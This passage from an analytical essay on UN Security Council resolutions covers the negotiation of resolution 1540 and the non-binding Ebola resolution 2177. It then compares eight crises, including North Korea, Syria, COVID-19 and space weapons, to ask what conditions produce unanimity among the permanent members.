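- a committee with a narrower task and a fixed maximum life;
- the grouping of all the paragraphs that begin with "decides", apart from the routine closing one, at the start, so that readers could see where the binding duties ended.

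"Henceforth" is one word in a non-binding part of the text, but Pakistan had an obvious reason to want it. The word would make it harder for other governments to use the resolution to demand an account of what Khan had sold, and to whom. The regrouping was more cosmetic, and Akram said it was for "presentational purposes". It seems to have come very late, because the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004), a press release from the day of the vote, still prints the paragraphs in their old order, with the committee in paragraph 9 and the treaty assurance in paragraph 11.

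Pakistan did not get everything it wanted, as the resolution kept Chapter VII and the disputed definitions. One duty even became stricter after the elected members received the text. In the March draft the Council only "calls upon" states to refrain from supporting non-state actors, while in the final version it "decides" that they shall refrain.

The sponsors did not need Pakistan's vote. By 28 April there were seven sponsors (France, the Philippines, Romania, Russia, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States), and China and Germany also favoured a resolution, which made the necessary nine votes. The sponsors probably made concessions because a unanimous vote would help persuade other governments to obey, and because a resolution on trafficking would have looked unconvincing if Pakistan had rejected it. Pakistan could also have caused delays. Arms Control Today reports that US officials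 wanted to finish before Pakistan took over the Council's presidency in May.

In his speech after the vote, Akram also said that Pakistan would file its report on time but would not accept any demand for access to its nuclear facilities, "much less inspections". He could take this position and still vote in favour because the resolution created no right of inspection. In a later statement at an open briefing on the resolution, Pakistan (2025) presented itself as an active participant in the negotiation.

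### What the rest of the world said

States outside the Council had no chance to discuss resolution 1373 in the chamber before the vote. For resolution 1540, Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland asked for an open debate, and campaign groups lobbied for one. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak at the debate on 22 April, so the Council's president, Gunter Pleuger of Germany, limited each speech to four minutes.

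Most of the criticism was about who was making the law, and hardly anyone denied the danger. Switzerland said duties like these should normally come from treaties that all states can help to write, and that the Council should legislate only in exceptional and urgent cases. Indonesia went further and said global legislation by the Council was inconsistent with the Charter. India warned that the Council was upsetting its balance with the General Assembly, and asked "who will monitor the monitors?" It also said it would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed.

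The sponsors' main answer was that a resolution would be faster than a treaty. The British representative said that the world should not have to wait for a treaty when nobody knew how long it would take or whether states would agree on one. Singapore, which was not on the Council, made the same argument. This is a reasonable defence of temporary rules, and New Zealand accepted the resolution as a "stopgap measure". But the draft set no expiry date for the core duties and did not commit anyone to negotiate a treaty to replace them.

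Many speakers also thought it unfair for nuclear-armed states to tell everyone else how to prevent proliferation while saying so little about their own disarmament. The early drafts had not mentioned disarmament. Datan suspects that the United States and the United Kingdom left it out so that they would have something to concede later. That is plausible, because a reference in the preamble would commit them to almost nothing.

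South Africa pointed out that hospitals, universities, laboratories and veterinary clinics all use materials that could also help make weapons, and that without an agreed list, neither they nor the customs service would know what to control.

The Council voted six days later. The final text met some of the requests and ignored others:

| Request in the debate | Who made it | Final text |
|---|---|---|
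| A committee lasting two years, not six months | European Union, Germany, Chile, United Kingdom | Accepted, as a maximum |
| Respect for national parliaments in the duty to pass laws | Brazil | Accepted: states act "in accordance with their national procedures" |
| More on disarmament | Algeria, Canada, South Africa and others | One more paragraph in the preamble, nothing operative |
| Chapter VII for the first three paragraphs only | Brazil, Algeria, Benin | Refused |
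| A list of controlled items | South Africa, Peru | Refused |
| A provisional regime, with a later review | Switzerland | Refused |
| A guarantee that individuals can go to court over violations of their rights | Sweden | Refused |

Council members were also pressing for some of the changes in private at the time, so we can't attribute them all to the debate. Brazil, for instance, had circulated its own proposals on 8 and 20 April. The sponsors seem to have given way most easily on timing and on language that protected national procedures. They refused the requests that would have narrowed the resolution's legal basis or made its duties provisional.

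Even after seven months, some governments thought the Council was moving too fast. In the UN Security Council record of the resumed debate, one speaker was surprised that the sponsors wanted a vote before the end of April and warned against measures "formulated in a hurried way". Most governments had received an official text only a few weeks earlier.

### Chapter VII without a threat of force

The dispute over Chapter VII was partly about Iraq. A year earlier the United States and the United Kingdom had invaded Iraq, claiming authority from earlier Council resolutions, although other members and many lawyers disagreed. Several governments feared that a breach of resolution 1540 might be used as a similar excuse for invasion. Cuba, which US officials had accused of research on biological weapons, said so openly.

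The sponsors insisted they had no such plan. France said that Chapter VII gave the Council a legal basis and showed how serious the situation was. Spain wanted to leave no doubt that the duties were binding. The British representative added that citing Chapter VII would help governments that had to pass difficult laws at home. Brazil and Algeria replied that the reference was unnecessary because Article 25 of the Charter already made Council decisions binding. The International Court's 1971 opinion supported them, but some governments still disputed that interpretation, so the sponsors had a practical reason not to rely on it.

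The final resolution stayed entirely under Chapter VII. Chile had asked the Council to state explicitly that the resolution involved no enforcement action, but the Council did not. It said only that it would monitor implementation and take "further decisions which may be required". Germany took this to mean that any enforcement would need a new Council decision. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) also concludes that the resolution does not authorise force. This is the natural reading, but critics who had asked for a written guarantee got only spoken assurances from the sponsors.

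### Why the committee got two years

Until February, the drafts did not propose a committee, and states would have reported to the Council's president or to the UN Secretary-General. The March draft added a committee that would last six months and gave states 90 days to report, the same deadline as in resolution 1373. Datan reports that the United States had resisted any follow-up body and accepted the final version only about two weeks before the vote.

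Almost nobody was satisfied with a six-month term for the committee. Spain and Canada thought it was too short for the committee to do its work, and Russia wanted at least a year. But Pakistan and Algeria did not want an open-ended body. A term of "no longer than two years" suited both groups because it gave the committee time to read the reports and set a date for it to close. States got six months to write their first report and could describe steps they still intended to take.

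All fifteen Council members would sit on the committee and decide by consensus, as on the terrorism committee, so Pakistan could block its decisions while it was on the Council. Germany regretted that the text had no explicit language on verification. The committee could read a government's report on its laws and guarded stores, but the resolution gave it no power to carry out inspections in the country.

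The two-year limit applied only to the committee. Paragraphs 1 to 3 have no end date, so states would still have had their duties even if the Council had let the committee close. In April 2006 the Council extended the committee's mandate for two more years, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

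## What did the Ebola resolution do, and was it binding?

On 18 September 2014 the Security Council again addressed a crisis resolution to every state, but this time it gave no orders. Resolution 2177 was about Ebola, a virus that causes an often fatal fever and was then spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in West Africa. All fifteen members voted for it, three days after the United States circulated a first draft. In the preamble the Council found that the outbreak threatened international peace and security. Such a finding normally allows the Council to use its Chapter VII powers, but lawyers disagree about whether it was using them here.

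### From the first cases to the vote

| Date in 2014 | Event | Days after confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Confirmation of the outbreak in Guinea | 0 |
| 20 June | The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières calls the epidemic "totally out of control" | 90 |
| 9 July | A Council press statement on West Africa mentions Ebola | 109 |
| 8 August | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency | 139 |
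| 29 August | The presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone appeal to the UN | 160 |
| 9 September | The United States suggests an emergency Council meeting | 171 |
| 15 September | The United States circulates a draft | 177 |
| 18 September | The Council adopts resolution 2177 | 180 |
| 19 September | The General Assembly backs a UN Ebola mission | 181 |

The Council therefore acted 180 days after the outbreak was confirmed and 41 days after the WHO's declaration. *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* (Burci and Quirin, 2014), written by two WHO lawyers, dates the start of the outbreak earlier, to late 2013, and the official notification to the WHO to March 2014.

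The WHO made its declaration under the International Health Regulations, which the O'Neill Institute's *A United Nations Security Council Resolution is Essential to Preventing the Threat* (2014) describes as a legally binding agreement among 196 states. Once the WHO's director-general declares a "public health emergency of international concern", she can issue temporary recommendations to governments. These are not binding, but a state that goes beyond them is expected to justify itself. One recommendation advised against general border closures and flight bans, but some governments imposed them anyway.

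Most governments still saw Ebola as a health problem in early August, but events in Liberia did a lot to change that. On 16 August protesters overran an isolation centre in the capital, Monrovia, and 17 patients escaped. The government then sealed off West Point, a slum of about 70,000 people. Residents clashed with security forces armed with tear gas and live ammunition, and a boy died. The Council had peacekeepers in Liberia, and Security Council Report's *October 2014 Monthly Forecast* (2014) reports that some of the countries supplying them had raised the possibility of withdrawing their soldiers. Ebola thus became urgent for the Council when Liberia was already on its agenda.

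In their letter of 29 August, the presidents of the three affected countries asked for urgent intervention and a UN resolution. They complained that border closures and cancelled flights amounted to "virtual economic sanctions and trade embargos" against their countries.

During consultations on Liberia, Samantha Power, the US ambassador and the Council's president for September, suggested the emergency meeting. Security Council Report's *Security Council Meeting and Resolution on Ebola Crisis* (2014) says her government's main aim was to raise the profile of the crisis. Council members held one round of negotiations on the draft resolution, and the United States and Russia also discussed it separately. On 17 September the United States put it under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a member objects by a deadline.

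The public meeting lasted five hours, and some 45 speakers followed the briefings and the vote, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). The meeting for resolution 1373 had lasted five minutes. One of the Ebola briefers, Jackson Niamah, who worked at a treatment centre in Monrovia, told the Council by video link that his colleagues were turning people away and that patients were dying at the door.

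### A disease as a threat to the peace

The Council first treated a health issue as a security threat in January 2000, when the US vice-president, Al Gore, chaired a debate on AIDS in Africa. The idea was controversial, and Russia and China did not speak. When the Council adopted resolution 1308 that July, it concentrated on the health of UN peacekeepers, which the reluctant members found easier to accept.

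The UN Security Council used stronger language about Ebola than about HIV/AIDS. In the preamble of *Resolution 1308 (2000)*, it stresses that the HIV/AIDS pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". In resolution 2177, it determines that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa "constitutes a threat to international ...", which describes a threat that already exists and uses the language of Article 39 of the Charter. A second AIDS resolution, in 2011, was milder than the first and referred to challenges to the "development, progress and stability of societies".

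Burci and Quirin write that the Council had never before considered a disease outbreak "as such" to be a threat to the peace. The resolution's wording supports them, because it calls the extent of the outbreak the threat. But in the paragraph before that finding, the Council warns that Ebola could lead to civil unrest and a worse security situation unless it was contained. France also told the meeting that the outbreak threatened peace particularly because some of the affected countries were just emerging from conflict. The Council might not have made the same finding about an equally large epidemic in stable countries.

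Russia was uneasy about the finding, so the negotiators added the words "in Africa". Together with "unprecedented extent", those words limit the finding to one outbreak on one continent, which makes it hard to apply to other diseases. The Council's 2001 finding on terrorism was broader and covered a whole category of events.

### Thirteen paragraphs and one "decides"

| Opening verb | Operative paragraphs | Main content |
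|---|---|---|
| "Encourages" | 1, 2, 12 | The three governments should speed up diagnosis, isolation and treatment; the WHO should strengthen its technical leadership |
| "Expresses concern" | 3 | Trade and travel restrictions are isolating the affected countries |
| "Calls on" | 4, 5, 6, 7 | States should lift general travel and border restrictions, let aid through, inform the public and send medical help |
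| "Urges" | 8, 9 | States and regional organisations should provide expertise; states should implement the WHO's temporary recommendations |
| "Commends" | 10 | Health and relief workers deserve credit; others should arrange their medical evacuation and treatment |
| "Requests" | 11 | The Secretary-General should help to speed up the UN's response |
| "Decides" | 13 | The Council will "remain seized of the matter" |

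Resolution 2177 uses "decides" only in its last paragraph, in a routine statement that the Council will keep the subject on its agenda. It does not mention Chapter VII. Unlike in resolutions 1373 and 1540, the Council set no deadline for states to report what they had done and created no committee to ask them.

"Calls on" can occasionally be binding, but the factors that the International Court of Justice considered in 1971 all indicate that it was not binding in resolution 2177. The verbs are soft, the sponsor mainly wanted publicity and aid, and the Council invoked no article that makes its decisions binding. A state that kept its border closed therefore did not violate the resolution, though it may have violated the International Health Regulations.

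Paragraph 9 is especially weak because it only urged states to follow the WHO's temporary recommendations, which were not binding themselves. The Council could have used Chapter VII to make them binding. The Council also recalled the International Health Regulations in the preamble and underlined the importance of abiding by them, but those commitments already existed.

In paragraph 4 the Council "also calls on airlines and shipping companies" to keep serving the region. This direct appeal is unusual, because the Council normally reaches companies through their governments. *The UN Security Council Takes up Ebola* (2014), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes this paragraph and the appeals to governments as "direct instructions". That seems too strong, since an airline could cancel its flights to Monrovia without breaking any Council rule. Addressing companies was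 probably easier because the Council was only asking, whereas an order would have raised the unsettled question of whether it can bind private actors.

### What lawyers disagree about

Few would argue that resolution 2177 ordered states to do anything, but people disagree about the status of its threat determination and what that determination allowed the Council to do next.

Opinio Juris says that the Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, apparently because of Russia's concerns. Völkerrechtsblog's *Infectious diseases as a new threat to international peace and security* treats the Council's determination of a threat to peace as one under Article 39, the first article of Chapter VII. *The Human Security Dimensions of Ebola*, a journal article, also places it under Chapter VII. Burci and Quirin write more cautiously that the determination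 "points to" Chapter VII as the legal basis, but that it appears only in the preamble and the Council took no enforcement action.

The Chapter VI reading is the hardest to defend. The Council named neither chapter, and there was no dispute between states to settle. Chapter VI refers to situations "likely to endanger" peace, wording the Council used for COVID-19 six years later. For Ebola it used "determining" and "threat to international peace and security", which closely follow Article 39. Russia's objection also makes more sense if the "threat" wording had some legal weight.

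But an Article 39 determination imposes no duties by itself, so states had the same obligations in September 2014 whether or not the finding was one. If it was, the Council could have adopted binding measures against Ebola without first debating whether an epidemic can threaten the peace. It never adopted any. Security Council Report's *S/PRST/2014/24* (2014) summarises a later presidential statement in which the Council repeated the finding and called for a stronger response.

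The sponsor of a future resolution on an unconventional danger could cite the finding as a precedent. According to Opinio Juris, it broadens the concept of what can trigger the Council's jurisdiction. An opponent could reply that the Council carefully limited the finding to an "unprecedented" outbreak in Africa.

Burci and Quirin doubt that Chapter VII would have helped much against Ebola, because there was no "target" for enforcement. This is true of sanctions, which need a state, group or person to target, but it is less convincing for general duties. The Council had already used Chapter VII in resolutions 1373 and 1540 to impose domestic duties on every state, and it could have ordered states to reopen their borders in the same way. In 2004, a panel convened by the UN Secretary-General had suggested a similar use of the Council's powers, although to enforce quarantines. Governments that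 had closed their borders out of fear would probably have resisted an order to open them, which seems a better explanation for the resolution's soft verbs.

### Why 134 states co-sponsored it

Resolution 2177 had more co-sponsors than any Council resolution before it. Co-sponsors add their names to a draft as supporters, and states outside the Council can do this even though they cannot vote.

The resolution had 134 co-sponsors, although the UN press release gives 130, the figure in Power's speech at the meeting. More states joined after she spoke, bringing the final number to 134, according to a note to the published version of her speech, *Remarks by Ambassador Samantha Power at an Emergency Security Council Meeting*. The official draft, which the UN Security Council (2014) reissued the day after the vote, also lists 134. The co-sponsors made up more than two-thirds of the UN's 193 members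 and included Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and all fifteen members of the Council.

Governments risked very little by supporting the resolution. It created no new duties and contained no accusations, and the countries it concerned had asked for it. A government could also sign it without promising aid.

Algeria, Cuba, India, Indonesia and Pakistan, which had criticised or worried about resolution 1540 in 2004, did not co-sponsor the Ebola resolution. This is only weak evidence that they objected to it. Cuba had just promised to send 165 doctors and nurses to Sierra Leone, and its vice-minister for foreign affairs spoke at the meeting. Brazil and South Africa, which had also criticised resolution 1540, did co-sponsor.

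The permanent members had no obvious reason to object. The resolution authorised no sanctions or force, left them in control of their own border policies, and proposed no action against their allies. All five were also sending help, which they could describe at the meeting. The United States was sending about 3,000 troops to set up a command centre in Liberia and support the relief effort. The United Kingdom was paying for hundreds of treatment beds in Sierra Leone, and France announced resources for Guinea. Russia had sent a specialist anti-epidemic team to Guinea, and China was sending supplies and experts.

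Russia and China may still have had doubts about treating disease as a security matter. In the UN's summaries of their speeches, both discussed medical aid, and neither endorsed the finding that Ebola threatened international peace. France, Rwanda, South Korea and Chile explicitly defended the Council's involvement. But the resolution required so little of Russia and China that they could support it without settling whether disease belonged on the Council's agenda. A veto would have meant blocking an appeal for doctors and field hospitals that three African governments had requested.

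### The UN Ebola mission

Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, not the Security Council, created the UN's Ebola mission, and resolution 2177 does not mention it. On 17 September he wrote to the presidents of the Council and the General Assembly that he had decided to establish a mission. He announced it at the Council meeting the next day as the United Nations Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER). On 19 September the General Assembly adopted resolution 69/1, which asked him to take the measures needed to set it up quickly. The Assembly's support mattered in practice because it controls the UN's budget.

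UNMEER was a new type of UN body. According to Burci and Quirin, Ban called it an "emergency health mission" under his own authority, and it was neither a peacekeeping operation nor a political mission. Its aims were to stop the outbreak, treat the infected, keep essential services running, preserve stability and prevent further outbreaks. UNMEER coordinated the UN bodies already working in the region, and the WHO led its health work. In October, Council members asked UN peacekeeping operations in West Africa to respond urgently to UNMEER's requests, within their existing mandates.

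### Money, staff and attention

Resolution 2177 provided no money and did not commit any state to sending staff. The UN estimated that the response would cost almost $1 billion over the next few months, and Ban told the Council that assistance had to increase about twentyfold.

Much of the aid that speakers praised on 18 September had been announced before the vote. The African Union authorised a humanitarian mission on 19 August. Cuba promised its medical team on 12 September, and on 16 September the World Bank announced a $105 million grant and President Barack Obama announced the American deployment. The resolution cannot have caused any of these decisions, although the American deployment was probably part of the same diplomatic push.

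The meeting may have had more effect than the resolution's text. The United States had asked the governments it invited to bring specific offers of money or supplies, and many speakers announced new pledges. The meeting gave governments a deadline and an audience for their announcements. Some of them would surely have given the aid anyway, perhaps a little later. Power warned at the meeting that the resolution would raise false hopes if action on the necessary scale did not follow.

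Aid increased that autumn. When the Council met in November, more than 15,000 people had caught the virus, but briefers said international efforts were "catching up", according to a United Nations summary. It is hard to say how much of the increase was due to resolution 2177, because the American deployment, UNMEER and growing public alarm all came at about the same time.

The Council contributed staff most clearly through a different resolution, 2176, which on 15 September extended the peacekeeping mission in Liberia for three months and paused the planned withdrawal of troops. The peacekeepers were already broadcasting health advice on their radio station. Ghana had allowed their air shuttle between Monrovia and Accra to resume, and the shuttle was to carry health workers to the affected areas.

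## Why do some shocks unite the permanent members and others not?

Resolutions 1373, 1540 and 2177 each followed an alarming event, had American backing from the start and passed 15-0. These three cases alone can't show whether alarm and American backing bring the permanent members together. They are well known because they passed, and both conditions may also have been present when the Council failed to agree. To learn what causes agreement, we also need to examine shocks after which the Council acted late, weakly or not at all.

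### Eight shocks compared

| Shock | Days to vote | Result | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 17 | Resolution 1373, 15-0 | Binding on all states under Chapter VII |
| Bush's call for a resolution on weapons of mass destruction, September 2003 | 218 (84 after Khan's confession) | Resolution 1540, 15-0 | Binding on all states under Chapter VII |
| North Korea's nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | 5 | Resolution 1718, 15-0 | Binding sanctions on one country under Chapter VII |
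| Chemical attack near Damascus, 21 August 2013 | 37 | Resolution 2118, 15-0 | Binding on Syria, according to most members, but without Chapter VII |
| Ebola outbreak, confirmed 22 March 2014 | 180 (41 after the WHO's declaration) | Resolution 2177, 15-0 | Not binding |
| COVID-19, declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020 | 112 | Resolution 2532, 15-0 | "Demands" a ceasefire, but without Chapter VII |
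| North Korea's long-range missile test, 24 March 2022 | 63 | Chinese and Russian vetoes, 13-2 | None |
| US confirmation that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, February 2024 | About 70 | Russian veto, 13-1, with China abstaining | None |

The day counts depend on the start date. For instance, North Korea launched more missiles the day before the 2022 vote, but the draft singled out the March launch. For COVID-19, the United Nations' *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted, backing UN's global humanitarian ceasefire call* (2020) gives 111 days, although 11 March to 1 July is 112.

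Six conditions might explain why some of these shocks produced agreement and others did not:

- The culprit is neither a permanent member nor an ally that one of them protects.
- Nobody seriously disputes the facts.
- Each permanent member can imagine itself as a victim.
- A permanent member sponsors the text.
- Usable wording already exists.
- The duties cost the permanent members little.

### North Korea in 2006 and 2022

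In October 2006 and again in May 2022, the United States asked the Council to punish North Korea for a weapons test. The Council agreed unanimously in 2006, but China and Russia vetoed the 2022 draft. The country accused and the sponsor were the same both times, so the votes make a better comparison than most.

North Korea announced its first nuclear test on a Monday, and the Council adopted resolution 1718 that Saturday in a 43-minute meeting. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2006), the resolution banned the supply of heavy weapons, nuclear technology and luxury goods to North Korea. It also imposed an asset freeze and a travel ban on people connected with the weapons programme.

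The process that led to resolution 1718 began months before North Korea's nuclear test, although the Council adopted the resolution only five days after it. After North Korea launched ballistic missiles in July 2006, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1695, and the United States told other governments to prepare for further measures. On 6 October, three days before the test, the Council issued a presidential statement warning against it. The UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1718(2006) Concerning the Nuclear Test* (2006) recalls both resolution 1695 and the statement in its opening paragraph. John Bolton, the US ambassador, said that his government would apply the resolution's ban using control lists that groups of supplier countries had already published.

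China's foreign ministry condemned the test the day it took place, even though China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961. Under the simplest version of the culprit condition, China should have blocked the resolution. The text also made agreement easier for China. It invoked Article 41, so it did not authorise force, and the Council only called upon states to inspect cargo going to and from North Korea. Wang Guangya, still China's ambassador, said his country did not approve of the inspections. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said sanctions should not go on indefinitely.

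Those reservations had become objections by 2022. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime* (2022) reports that the United States had spent nine weeks circulating a draft to tighten sanctions on North Korea. The United States could cite resolution 2397 of 2017, in which the Council had decided to take further measures if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. By the American count, North Korea had since launched six in five months. Thirteen members voted for the draft, but China and Russia vetoed it. DW's *China, Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022) describes this as the Council's first split over North Korea since it began punishing the country in 2006.

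Zhang Jun, the Chinese ambassador, said that ten sanctions resolutions had not solved the problem, and blamed the United States for failing to reciprocate North Korea's conciliatory steps in 2018. He also raised American strategy in the Indo-Pacific and cooperation on nuclear submarines, which had little to do with North Korean missiles. China and Russia both wanted a presidential statement instead of a resolution. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, replied that her government had proposed press statements after many of the launches and had been told they might destabilise the peninsula.

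The biggest change since 2017 was probably in relations between the permanent members. Russia had invaded Ukraine a month before the March launch, and China and the United States were open rivals. The missiles were no less visible than before, and the Council had more ready-made wording than in 2006. Another plausible reason is that each new round of sanctions offered less benefit and put more of the burden on China, North Korea's main trading partner. China and Russia may also regard a missile test as less serious than a nuclear test, but that can't be the whole explanation, because both had voted for resolution 2397, which responded to a missile launch.

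In April 2022, the General Assembly adopted a rule that it must hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2022) gives 8 June as the date of the debate on the North Korea veto. The Assembly can embarrass a permanent member with such a debate, but it can't overturn the veto.

### Syria: a deal with the culprit's protector

On 21 August 2013 a chemical weapons attack killed many people in a suburb of Damascus. The Syrian government was a close Russian ally, and the Council had not adopted a resolution on the Syrian war for 17 months. UN investigators confirmed that chemical weapons had been used. France said all the clues pointed to the government, but Russia suggested that rebels were responsible.

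The agreement was reached outside the Council. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, and on 14 September American and Russian negotiators in Geneva agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons instead. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) adopted detailed procedures for the removal on 27 September, and the Council endorsed them the same evening in resolution 2118. In the verbatim record of the UN Security Council (2013), Sergei Lavrov, by then Russia's foreign minister, called the resolution "fully in keeping" with the Geneva agreement. The Geneva deal came 24 days into the 37, and the Council adopted the resolution only 13 days later.

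The resolution required Syria to give up its chemical weapons and admit inspectors to any site. It did not identify who had carried out the attack, and it imposed no sanctions. The United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013) records the views of the deal's two sponsors. Lavrov stressed that the Council had not acted under Chapter VII or allowed coercive measures, while John Kerry, the US secretary of state, called the resolution legally binding. They could both be right, because the International Court reasoned in 1971 that Council decisions can bind states even when they are not made under Chapter VII.

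The resolution also provided that the Council would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria did not comply, but this would have taken another vote, which Russia could veto. Lavrov said that violations must be "100 per cent proven".

Russia therefore accepted binding duties for Syria, its ally, while keeping control over punishment. It also avoided American air strikes on Syria, which a veto could not have prevented. Syria is an awkward precedent because a credible threat to act without the Council seems to have done more to produce agreement than the horror of the attack, and few sponsors can make such a threat.

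The elected members had little influence. Guatemala's foreign minister said he had joined the consensus because of the urgency, although he had wanted a greater role in developing the text.

### Why COVID-19 took longer than Ebola

The permanent members shared the harm from COVID-19 more than from any other shock in the table, and by the time of the vote the virus had killed people in all five countries. Yet the Council took more than twice as long after the WHO's declaration to act on COVID-19 as it had to act on Ebola, which had mostly stayed in West Africa.

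On 23 March 2020 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appealed for a worldwide ceasefire so that governments and aid workers could fight the coronavirus. In the Council, France took the lead on this simple proposal among the permanent members, and Tunisia among the elected ones. Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council’s Coronavirus Response* (2020), an analysis from an organisation that studies armed conflict, reports that nobody fundamentally opposed the idea.

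The quarrel was about blame. The United States at first demanded that the text refer to the "Wuhan virus", after the Chinese city where doctors found the first cases. After President Donald Trump suspended American funding for the WHO in April, his government also refused to let the text mention it. China wanted to prevent criticism of its handling of the outbreak, and saw a chance to embarrass the United States for abandoning the WHO. In May, American and Chinese diplomats in New York were ready to accept an indirect reference to the WHO, but Washington rejected the compromise. Some members wanted to call a vote to see if anyone would use a veto, but France and Tunisia declined and eventually found a reference that everyone could accept.

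The Council adopted resolution 2532 on 1 July, 100 days after Guterres's appeal. The United Nations' *Security Council Underlines Support for Secretary-General's Global Ceasefire Appeal* (2020) explains that the Council demanded an immediate end to hostilities in all situations on its agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. The resolution exempted military operations against Islamic State, al-Qaida and other groups that the Council lists as terrorist. Crisis Group notes that Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had refused limits on their counter-terrorism operations.

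The delay mattered because some armed groups had welcomed the appeal in the spring, but many had resumed fighting by July. According to Crisis Group, only one party to a conflict, Colombia's National Liberation Army, cited the resolution when it offered to stop fighting, and the Colombian government rejected the offer. Crisis Group admits that an earlier resolution might not have worked either.

Crisis Group suggests two reasons why Ebola was easier for the Council than COVID-19. The UN already had peacekeepers and aid staff in the affected region, so the Council had something practical to support. The United States also led the Ebola response and worked with China, while neither country organised a global effort against COVID-19. Both explanations are plausible. The second fits the record of the negotiations better, because a lack of practical tools could explain a weak resolution but not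 three months of argument over how to mention the WHO.

### Nuclear weapons in space

In February 2024 President Joe Biden confirmed that the United States had intelligence about a weapon Russia was developing, which officials suspected was a nuclear device for destroying satellites. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already prohibits its parties, which include all five permanent members, from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States and Japan proposed a resolution affirming that obligation, and more than 60 states co-sponsored it.

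The draft required very little of states. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt First-Ever Resolution on Arms Race* summarises it as a reminder to comply with the Outer Space Treaty and an appeal for further measures, which could include new agreements with verification. Although every permanent member has satellites to lose, Russia vetoed the text on 24 April and China abstained. Kuramitsu (2024), in *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty*, writes that the veto increased concern that Russia was developing such a weapon.

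The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called the draft a "cynical ploy", according to Saudi Gazette's *Russia vetoes US-backed UN resolution to ban nuclear weapons in space* (2024). He may have been partly right about the sponsors' motives. Sponsors sometimes put a text to a vote because they expect an opponent to veto it. Everyone could tell this draft was about Russia without it naming the country, and a Russian veto would be useful publicity for the United States.

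Russia then offered a broader draft calling on countries to ban all weapons in space. On 20 May it received seven votes in favour and seven against, with Switzerland abstaining. This was two short of the nine votes it needed, so its opponents did not need a veto. A similar Russian proposal, backed by China, had failed by the same margin in April (Kuramitsu, 2024, *Security Council Rejects Second Russian Space Resolution*).

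### Which conditions seem necessary?

| Case | Culprit has no protector | Facts agreed | All five could be victims | Permanent member as sponsor | Wording ready | Low cost to the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1373 (2001) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1540 (2004) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| 1718 (2006) | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2118 (2013) | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
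| 2177 (2014) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2532 (2020) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| North Korea veto (2022) | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Space veto (2024) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these entries are debatable. Resolution 1540 is marked "partly" for the culprit because Khan came from Pakistan, which had close ties to both China and the United States, although the Council named no country. COVID-19 had no culprit in the usual sense, but the United States treated China as one.

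Imposing little on the permanent members is the only condition that all six adopted resolutions met and neither vetoed draft fully met. This condition looks necessary, but sponsors often meet it by removing whatever a permanent member won't accept. For example, the permanent members dropped interdiction from resolution 1540 for China and left Chapter VII out of resolution 2118. A sponsor willing to remove enough can usually get some text adopted, so the condition is more useful for predicting what a resolution will contain than whether there will be one.

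The culprit condition is too strict, because the Council acted against North Korea in 2006 and Syria in 2013. A weaker version fits all eight cases. It requires that no permanent member is itself the accused and that, if a member's ally is, the member has either lost patience with it or received something in return. It would be circular to infer from a yes vote that China had lost patience, but both cases have separate evidence. China publicly condemned the North Korean test before the 2006 vote, and the United States and Russia published an agreement on Syria in 2013.

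The permanent members need to agree only on the facts that the text relies on. In 2013 they agreed that someone had used chemical weapons and that Syria possessed them. They disagreed about who had used them, so the resolution did not name anyone responsible. The COVID-19 resolution similarly passed without assigning blame for the pandemic. The main evidence for the space draft was American intelligence about a weapon that only a few governments could examine.

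Resolutions seem to pass faster when drafters can borrow existing wording. They had the least to borrow for Resolution 1540, which took the longest. But they had plenty for the two vetoed drafts, so existing wording can't produce agreement by itself.

These cases cannot establish whether a permanent member has to sponsor the text, because one did so every time. That partly reflects the Council's usual practice. Helou and Hosli (2026) analysed sponsorship of Council drafts from 2009 to 2023 and found that the permanent members remain prominent sponsors, particularly France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia's space drafts failed, so sponsorship by a permanent member is not enough to get a text adopted.

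Shared vulnerability explains unity among the permanent members less well than one might expect. It probably helped resolution 1373 pass, because every government could imagine terrorists hijacking its own aircraft. But it was strongest during COVID-19, and the two largest powers still argued for months. Chemical weapons in Syria hardly threatened the permanent members directly, yet the Council acted in 37 days.

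With eight cases and six conditions, changing one or two entries could alter these conclusions. The entries are also judgements, and anyone making them already knows how the votes turned out. The table leaves out the many shocks that never led to a vote.

### What makes the Council move faster?

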